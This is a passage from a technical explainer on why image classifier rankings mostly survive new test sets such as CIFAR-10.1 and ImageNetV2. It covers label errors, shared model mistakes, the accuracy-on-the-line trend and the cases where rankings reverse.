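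Recht and colleagues tried to find out whether the new images were of a different kind from the originals. They added 1,010 new images to the 50,000 training images, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011 new images. In two attempts its accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. If the new images had been of a kind unfamiliar to the network, its accuracy might have improved more. But the experiment could have missed a real gain of a point or so, because the new images made up only 2% of the training data and, with 1,011 test images, each accuracy is uncertain by about 2 points either way.

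They also trained networks to tell the two test sets apart, using 1,600 images from each set, and tested them on 800 others, half of them from the new set. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This rules out obvious differences, such as in colour or framing, but not a shift large enough to explain the whole drop in accuracy. The 15-layer VGG network, for example, mislabels 7.0% of the original images and 15.1% of the new ones. A rule that called an image new whenever this network mislabelled it, and original otherwise, would be right about 54% of the time on an equal mix of the two sets, which is within the best network's interval of 49.6% to 56.6%.

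*Harder or Different?*, by Lu and colleagues, introduced CIFAR-10.2, which is well suited to testing whether replicated images are harder or just different because it includes its own training images. An analyst can train one network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and another on the 10,000 from CIFAR-10.2, then test both networks on both test sets. If the new images are only harder, both networks will do worse on CIFAR-10.2. If they are only different, each network will do best on the test set that matches its training images. The files also list the Tiny Images keyword for every picture, so the analyst can check whether the added errors are concentrated in a few keywords.

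The added error on CIFAR-10.1 seems to come partly from the networks' training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the new images themselves. Networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy, but less than CIFAR-10 networks with the same original score. *Accuracy on the Line* also presents a linear trend between its models' original accuracy and their accuracy on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Different annotators chose the images for CIFAR-10.2, so the trend probably doesn't depend on the particular choices of the two people who selected CIFAR-10.1.

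On ImageNet, much of the distribution gap comes from noise in the selection frequencies. Correcting for this noise reduces the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 3.6 points.

### People on the same images

If the new images are harder only because they are blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled, people should also do worse on them. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both CIFAR-10 test sets and did slightly better on the new ones. But there were only 115 new images, so each student's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Averaging the nine scores doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the students all saw the same images. People are therefore unlikely to do much worse on these new images, but they could still do several points worse.

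Shankar and colleagues ran a much larger study on ImageNet. Three of them first spent three months reviewing 182,597 answers that 72 models gave for 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and marked each answer right or wrong. An image could have several right answers. Five people then trained on other ImageNet images, wrote a guide to the classes that are easy to confuse, and labelled 1,000 images from each test set in random order. They took a median of 26 seconds per image. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies as errors. AdvProp and FixRes are networks from 2019.

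| Model or person | Error on ImageNet | Error on ImageNetV2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.8% | 24.3% | 1.5 |
| AdvProp | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.8 |
| FixRes | 4.5% | 10.4% | 2.3 |
| Person A | 8.1% | 8.9% | 1.1 |
| Person B | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.2 |
| Person C | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Person D | 4.3% | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| Person E | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.3 |

FixRes and person D were almost equally accurate on the original images, but FixRes made twice as many mistakes on the new ones. The human ratios could easily differ from 1 by chance. Person E made 27 mistakes on the original images and 35 on the new ones, which gives an interval for the ratio of about 0.8 to 2.1. The interval for FixRes is 1.6 to 3.2. FixRes had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, so a much larger training set did not remove the added error.

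All five participants helped write the study, and A, B and C had seen the test images during the first review, at least six months earlier. D and E had not, and their results show the same pattern. On images that the participants typically labelled within a minute, the accuracy of FixRes still fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, so the time people spent on difficult images does not fully explain their advantage.

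These results are strong evidence against wrong labels as the main cause of the remaining drop, since reviewers had checked every answer. They can't show what makes the new images harder for networks. One possible cause is the kind of fragility that attackers exploit with tiny, deliberate changes to an image. But Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist such changes, and its results lay almost exactly on the same line as those of the other networks.

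### Missing labels and wrong labels

Accepting several right answers per image made the drop smaller but didn't remove it. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 12.8 points on ImageNetV2 by ordinary top-1 scoring and 8.4 points by the reviewed labels. Its error ratio is 1.54 under both scoring methods, because using the reviewed labels lowered its error on both test sets by about a third.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNetV2 having more pictures with several valid labels, rather than to real failures by the models. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found more than one label in 48% of the ImageNetV2 images, while Shankar and colleagues found more than one in only 18% of the original ImageNet images.

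Those two percentages can't be compared directly because they depend on how readily the annotators accept a second label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that strong models still make, cites an evaluation of original ImageNet images that found several labels for 40% to 60% of them. Shankar and colleagues used the same annotators and the same rule for both test sets, as a fair comparison requires, and every model they tested still lost 5 to 8 points. Extra valid labels therefore explain part of the drop, but how much they explain depends on how lenient the scoring is.

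Relabelling the old images can also reveal a kind of overfitting that testing on new images may miss. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had models propose labels for the 50,000 validation images. They kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, and asked five people to judge the proposals for each of the other 24,889 images. They ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the rest because no label passed.

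Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half. This pattern of diminishing returns was absent from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

The desktop computer class shows how this can happen. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which object ImageNet's labellers tended to name. A model can learn such habits from the training labels without anyone tuning on the test set. If a replication repeats the labelling procedure, it may repeat the habits too, and then neither the error ratio nor the ranking will reveal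 them. The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues gives similar evidence, since models trained with text gained more from the corrected labels than supervised models did.

Labels can also be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, then had five people check each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. They confirmed problems with 15 labels in MNIST (0.15% of the images), 54 in CIFAR-10 (0.54%) and 2,916 in ImageNet (5.8%). Experts later found problems in 16% of a sample of ImageNet images that the program hadn't flagged, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. In most of these cases, the image had a second valid label.

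Even half a percent of problem labels matters for a very accurate model. The PyramidNet made about 160 mistakes on the original CIFAR-10 images. If all 54 problem labels were among them, and CIFAR-10.1 had the same share of problem labels, removing the images with those labels from both sets would raise the model's error ratio from 2.8 to about 3.7. Wrong labels can't explain its added error unless they are much more common in the new set.

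Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images for which people had agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the order. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set if such images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

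That reversal calls for some caution because the program that flagged the images used ResNet-50's predictions and proposed the corrected labels from them. The selection therefore favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably its close relatives. The researchers report a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but it is based on only 18 images.

### From symptom to likely cause

Several causes can act at once, and some produce the same pattern in the scores. The last column of the table gives a way to tell them apart.

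| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios close to 1, with wide intervals | Sampling error | Collect more new images, or pair the models' answers |
| Every model does worse, including old and little-tuned methods, and the order holds | Harder images | Measure selection frequencies again with new annotators |
| The newest models lose the most points, and the slope of new accuracy against old is below 1 | Adaptive overfitting with diminishing returns | Cross-validate the designs on the original data |
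| Every model loses about the same number of points | Uniform inflation of the old scores, or a distribution shift | Use a randomly held-back part of the original collection |
| Networks trained on the new source do better on the new set and worse on the old one | A different kind of image | Compare errors by keyword, class or source |
| The drop shrinks when any valid label counts | More images with several valid labels | Have the same people relabel both sets, mixed together |
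| The best models agree with each other but not with the label | Wrong labels, or a weakness the models share | Ask people who can see neither the label nor the models' answers |
| Trained people do worse on the new set too | Unclear images or wrong labels | Inspect the images that people got wrong |
| Trained people do equally well on both sets, but models do worse | Images that are harder only for models | Compare the models' errors by object size, pose and background |
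| Large gaps between random halves of one test set | Too few independent examples, or a faulty split | Count the people or events behind the images, and check how the builder made the split |

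## Why the order usually holds and where it breaks

Most pairs of models keep their order on the new images, whatever makes those images harder. An image-by-image comparison of two models shows why. Suppose B is more accurate than A on the original test set. Let $w$ be the share of images that only B gets right and $l$ the share that only A gets right, so B leads by $w-l$. If these shares become $w'$ and $l'$ on the new test set, B falls behind only if $l' > w'$.

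Suppose A is right on 60% of the original images and B on 70%. If B gets right nearly everything that A does, the share of images only B gets right ($w$) might be 12%, and the share only A gets right ($l$) 2%. A would move ahead only if the images it alone gets right became more than six times as common relative to those B alone gets right. If the two models made their mistakes independently, $w$ would be 28% and $l$ 18%, and a factor of 1.6 would be enough. B's ten-point lead is therefore much safer when B is seldom wrong where A is right.

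### How alike image classifiers are

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. For each pair, they measured the share of images that both models got right or both got wrong. This share averaged 85%, but would have averaged 62% if models with the same accuracies had made mistakes independently. The 66 models were all right on 27.8% of the images and all wrong on 4.7%.

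Two models with the average accuracy of 75.6% that match on 85% of images must share about 69% of their mistakes. The overlap is also large on CIFAR-10. Mania and colleagues used a program to design networks automatically, then picked 20 of the candidates at random. These networks averaged 96.8% accuracy and pairs matched on 97.5% of images on average, so a typical pair shared about 60% of its mistakes. Candidates from a single search are probably more alike than networks from different laboratories, so it seems reasonable to assume that published CIFAR-10 models share half of their mistakes.

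This similarity also limits adaptive overfitting. If two models give nearly the same answers, testing the second adds little chance of a lucky score. By the standard calculation, a test set of 50,000 images is enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, all to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume the models were fixed in advance. When researchers choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the guarantee has to cover every model they might have tried, so the test set can reliably measure far fewer models.

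### From shared mistakes to a straight line

Mania and Sra used this similarity to explain why new accuracy plotted against old accuracy falls close to a line. The first of their two assumptions is that $l$ is small for every pair of models. In the same 66 ImageNet models, $l$ was below 9% for all pairs and below 5% for about three quarters of them. It was smaller for pairs further apart in accuracy.

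Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones get right. The table groups the images by which models get them right and shows two possible new test sets.

| Models that are right | Original test set | New set, even change | New set, uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| B and C | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Only C | 10% | 12% | 0% |
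| None | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| Accuracy of A, B, C | 60, 70, 80% | 50, 62, 74% | 50, 90, 90% |

B leads A by the images in the second row, and C leads B by those in the third. In the even case, both groups grow by a factor of 1.2, so each extra point of accuracy on the original set becomes 1.2 points on the new one, and the three models lie on a line. In the uneven case, B's lead over A grows fourfold and C's lead over B disappears, which puts B 20 points above the line from A to C. Even then, no model falls behind a weaker one, and none can as long as the better models correctly classify every image that the weaker ones do.

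The line therefore needs a second assumption, which rules out very uneven changes. Three models can be right or wrong on an image in eight combinations. Mania and Sra leave out the two in which all three are right or all three are wrong, because a change in those moves every model's accuracy by the same amount. For each of the other six, let $P$ be its share of the original images and $Q$ its share of the new ones. They require that

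$$(1-\delta_1)P-\nu_1 \;\le\; Q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)P+\nu_2,$$

where smaller values of $\delta$ and $\nu$ mean that the two test sets are closer. A new set can be much harder and still count as close, if most of the added difficulty comes from images that defeat every model.

On ImageNetV2, the share of every combination is between 0.69 times its ImageNet share minus 0.5 percentage points and 1.38 times that share plus 0.8 points. Within these limits, the middle model of the three in the example can be at most 5.5 points from the line between the other two. Real models get some images wrong that weaker models get right, and if $l$ can be as large as 5%, the maximum distance rises to 8.4 points.

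Model rankings can change even when the new test set is close to the old one, if the models are not similar to each other. Mania and Sra give an example in which three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% make their mistakes independently. On a new test set as close to the old one as ImageNetV2 is to ImageNet, their accuracies could become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which would put the weakest model about seven points ahead of the middle one.

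The same limits give a rough idea of how large a lead has to be to be safe. For a pair with an $l$ of 5%, the worst case is that $l$ grows to 8.5% on ImageNetV2 and $w$ shrinks by about a third, so only a lead of about 9 points on the original images is certain to survive. For 95% of the combinations, however, Mania and Sra could use much narrower limits, which make a lead of a little over 3 points enough. Smaller leads usually survive too, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

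The guarantee is weaker for CIFAR-10.1, where some of the rarer combinations nearly tripled in frequency. The argument also can't be used to predict a line, because measuring how close two test sets are requires the models' answers on both. Nor does it explain why the models are so alike, though Mania and Sra mention the training data and the types of model as possible reasons.

Their explanation suggests that a model's rank is more likely to change when it makes different mistakes from the other models. Such a model has a large $w$ and $l$ against them, so a small change in the images can reverse their order. Even similar models can change places if the new test set has many more of the few images on which the weaker model wins.

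### How far the line extends

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) is still the widest test of the line. It covered more than 3,000 models and five training datasets. It scored each model on images like its training images and on a shifted set, then fitted a line to the accuracies on the probit scale. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy on the shifted set the line accounted for.

| Original images | New images | Variation explained |
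|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, from ImageNet | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random pixel noise | 44% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 88.1% |
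| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, networks trained from scratch | 53.6% |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training images only moved it along the line. We'd expect this if stronger models also get right most of the images that weaker ones do. Even with a fit of 99%, models with similar accuracy can still swap ranks.

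The failure on pixel noise depends on the kind of noise. Standard pixel noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for 93% of the variation. Coping with independent noise is presumably a separate skill, and accuracy on clean photographs is a poor predictor of it.

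The line fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to decide whether a small patch contains tumour. Among networks with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Since all these networks had an original error of 5%, their error ratios ranged from 1 to about 10. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the original score does not indicate which networks depend on the stain.

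These results are five years old, but *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* found a similarly close relation between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 in 2025.

### Designs that keep their order after retraining

Network designs can also keep their ranking when they are trained on different images. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built ImageNot to be as different as possible from ImageNet, matching only its scale and number of classes, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Salaudeen and Hardt trained network designs on ImageNot from scratch and found that they kept their ImageNet order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the gains from one design to the next were also similar.

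Networks tested on ImageNetV2 have already been trained on ImageNet and keep any patterns specific to it that they learned, whereas the ImageNot experiment retrains each network design from scratch on ImageNot. Its results therefore show that the designs that learn best from one large, varied image collection also learn best from another. They don't show how well a network already trained on ImageNet would do on other images.

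*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* reports that networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on LAIONet, a version of ImageNet that Shirali and Hardt assembled by searching captions in a large web collection. They attribute the drop to how the images were chosen. ImageNet's makers had people look at each picture, which favours stereotypical examples of a class, while searching only the captions lets in more varied ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* nevertheless describes the model rankings as stable.

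Two other studies of retrained designs limit what can be concluded from ImageNot. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) drew 500 convolutional network designs at random and trained each from scratch on several datasets. Designs with low error on ImageNet also tended to have low error on a dataset of insects, but they tended to have high error on a dataset called Powerline.

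*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) covers six datasets collected for practical purposes. On four of them, designs more recent than VGG brought little or no progress, since each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with a gain of less than 0.05 points on the new task. The gain was 0.11 points for one set of wildlife photographs and 0.29 for microscope images of proteins in cells. At a rate of 0.05, a design that leads by four points on ImageNet would be expected to lead by 0.2 points on the new task, a gap that chance can easily reverse. The ImageNet ranking is then almost useless for choosing among modern designs, even though the underlying order has not reversed.

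### Models trained on web images and captions

To say that a model is unusually robust, we need to know what to expect from its original accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure for this, called effective robustness. It starts with a curve $\beta$, fitted to ordinary models, that predicts new accuracy from original accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

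$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_\text{new} - \beta(\text{acc}_\text{orig}).$$

A positive value means a lower error ratio than ordinary models have at the same original error. A model with a positive value can still make more mistakes on the new images than other models, because its predicted accuracy may have been low. The study therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much a change to a model raises its accuracy on the new images. Among 204 models, only a few changes improved both measures, and none improved both by much.

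In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million web images paired with captions. It can classify pictures without further training by comparing them with written class names. Mania and Sra noted that it was the only model with improved robustness on ImageNetV2, although other models had also learned from very large collections. They guessed that its mistakes differed from those of earlier models but did not test this.

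CLIP's robustness probably comes mainly from the kinds of image in its training data rather than their number, according to an experiment cited in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022). But varied training data doesn't always move a model off the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, pretraining on ImageNet gave networks a different line on the wildlife camera images, but only moved them along the usual line on satellite images. One conjecture is that ImageNet teaches networks to recognize things from many angles, which helps with a camera in a new place but not with pictures taken from directly overhead.

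CLIP's advantage on replications was also modest. On CIFAR-10.2, two versions scored only slightly above the line for ordinary models. Its advantage is much larger when the new images differ more from the old ones.

### Rankings that change with the strength of a shift

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a shift in small steps. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, and trained a small add-on to the generator for each class and each of 14 shifts, such as snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style. Turning up the add-on makes the same scene gradually snowier or more like a painting. They removed pictures that no longer seemed to show the right object, which left about 32,000 at each strength, and tested more than 40 classifiers on the rest.

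The next table shows errors calculated from some of their average accuracies. In the table, "CLIP" means the versions without further training on ImageNet. The ratios are rough because the published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Training images | Error, no shift | Error, strongest shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | ImageNet | 7% | 21% | 3.0 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | ImageNet | 8% | 23% | 2.9 |
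| DeiT3, base | ImageNet | 9% | 21% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 9% | 28% | 3.1 |
| CLIP, large | Web images with captions | 12% | 17% | 1.4 |
| CLIP, base | Web images with captions | 13% | 19% | 1.5 |

Without a shift, the two CLIP models are the worst of the six. They are still behind the larger ConvNeXt at the middle shift strength, slightly ahead of it at the next, and the best of the six at the strongest. The larger ConvNeXt would therefore rank first in a study with only a mild shift but behind both CLIP models in a study with only a strong one, and both rankings would be correct.

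CLIP's lead may be overstated, because Dünkel and colleagues removed failed pictures with a filter based largely on CLIP's own measure of how well a picture matches its class. The filter doesn't depend on any model trained on ImageNet, which avoids one bias, but it may have removed pictures that CLIP would have misclassified. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among models trained only on ImageNet, and their order changes too. DeiT3 starts a point behind the tiny ConvNeXt and finishes two points ahead.

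The changes in rank also depend on the kind of shift. The ranking stayed the same at every strength of cartoon style, but in painting style an older transformer called ViT lost less accuracy than its rivals at low strength and more at high strength. These rankings are by accuracy lost, not by accuracy itself. Dünkel and colleagues treated two models as different whenever their one-standard-error intervals did not overlap, which is a lenient test, so some of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance.

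More training on ImageNet made CLIP more accurate but less resistant to shifts. Averaged over the shifts, the base version's errors grew 23% as much as AlexNet's before this training and 48% as much after it, even though the model made fewer errors overall after the training. A low error ratio is therefore not a reason to choose a model over one that makes fewer errors on the images that matter.

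### When better scores go with worse results

A downward-sloping line would be worse than no line, because the models with the best original scores would then tend to do worst on the new test set. A misleading cue is the simplest way to produce such a line. Suppose model A ignores backgrounds and classifies 90% of all pictures correctly. Model B relies on backgrounds and is right on 95% of pictures with the usual background but only 60% of those with an unusual one. If 5% of the original pictures have unusual backgrounds, B leads with 93.3%. If 20% of the new pictures do, B falls to 88%, below A's 90%. A is more accurate than B whenever unusual backgrounds make up more than a seventh of the pictures.

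Teney and colleagues found this kind of reversal on the Camelyon17 tissue images. They started with ten networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random starts and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained groups of 24 last layers with an added penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features.

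In nearly all of the ten networks, more training slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The differences in original accuracy were small, but the pattern was obvious among the classifiers trained to rely on different features, whose original accuracy varied more. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the original hospitals and the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains at the original hospitals came with losses at the new one.

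Teney and colleagues also showed how a study can miss an inverse relation between original and new accuracy. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward trends disappeared and left a vertical band. Earlier researchers had mostly compared finished networks of different designs, which may behave more alike than their designs suggest. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five further datasets. They concede that it's hard to say how common such cases are, and they place ImageNetV2 at the mildest end of the range, where original accuracy remains a good guide.

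Changing the selection of images can be enough to reverse the relation. On CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CIFAR images cited by Teney and colleagues, models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple kind of classifier that wrong labels can cause large errors on shifted data when the classifier can use irrelevant features to fit them. Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data can then become negatively correlated.

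The rising line relating models' accuracy on the old and new test sets may partly reflect which test sets researchers have used. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* summarizes a 2025 argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that the line appears when misleading cues go with the same labels in both test sets. Reversing that association in one set should break the line. A dataset replication repeats the original procedure, so it will tend to preserve these cues.

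The background study shows that unusual backgrounds alone don't have to change the order. It used 40 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 63% to 89%. With half of them, it searched for the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, which put airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea, for example. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half averaged 50.3% accuracy with random assignments and 43.7% with the hardest one. The hardest backgrounds thus also misled classifiers that weren't used to choose them, but no classifier with a reliable lead over another fell reliably behind it. A misleading cue changes the order only if some models rely on it much more than others.

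### One ranking and two other hospitals

Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, asked whether a ranking from one medical dataset holds at other hospitals. Their images come from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that films the digestive tract. They trained 11 pretrained networks in the same way on Kvasir-Capsule, a Norwegian dataset, then tested them on CV2024, a dataset from a hospital in Delhi, and Galar, a German dataset. The three datasets have different classes, so Hanson and Jha compared the networks only on the eight that all three share. They ranked the networks by macro F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and counts every class equally.

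Checking a ranking on one new test set may not show how well it carries over to another. The ranking on the Norwegian images carried over fairly well to the German ones (Galar), with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, but hardly to the Indian ones (CV2024), where the correlation was 0.19. Swin-B came first on the Norwegian and German images but fifth on the Indian ones. ConvNeXt came first on the Indian images but seventh on the Norwegian and ninth on the German ones.

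Chance could explain the difference between the two correlations, since each is based on only 11 networks. Their approximate 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 0.2 to 0.9 for Galar and from about -0.5 to 0.7 for CV2024. The Norwegian ranking was also already unstable. When Hanson and Jha trained on each half of the dataset and tested on the other, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57.

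But some of the differences between datasets are probably real. When Hanson and Jha retrained two of the networks from different random starts, the scores typically varied by about 0.01, whereas Swin-B's average score fell by 0.12, from 0.31 on the Norwegian images to 0.19 on the Indian ones. The study is therefore good evidence that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, but weaker evidence about which rankings do.

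### Choosing the models and the test sets

If every model in a comparison was trained only on ImageNet, an unchanged ranking is weak evidence about how a new model trained on captioned web images will rank. An analyst should therefore include models with different training data, fit the usual line to the other models, and check whether these fall on it. The models' saved predictions on the original images can give a warning before anyone collects new ones. If two models each have an error of 20% and share 69% of their mistakes, one will be right and the other wrong on about 12% of the original images. If a new model with the same error differs in this way from established models on 25% of the images, its place in the ranking is much less secure.

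Including some networks from earlier in training also helps. Analysts often test only the models with the best original scores, which can hide an inverse relation between original and new scores because the models needed to detect it are left out. On the capsule images, FocalNet ranked eighth on the Norwegian data and second on Galar, so a shortlist of the top five would have excluded it.

Several new test sets are better than one if they differ in kind. After one replication of the original test set, a set from another source, or one that changes a likely cue such as the background, is more informative than a second replication. Each set should have its own ranking, with uncertainty intervals, because averaging the results would hide the disagreements that the extra sets are meant to reveal.

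Error ratios carry over even less well than rankings. In *CNS-Bench*, the larger ConvNeXt's ratio on the same 14 shifts is about 1.1 at a mild strength, 2.1 at a higher one and 3.0 at the highest. A hospital or a wildlife survey therefore can't work out from a ratio of 1.6 on ImageNetV2 how many more mistakes to expect on pictures from its own cameras. It needs labelled pictures from those cameras to estimate that.
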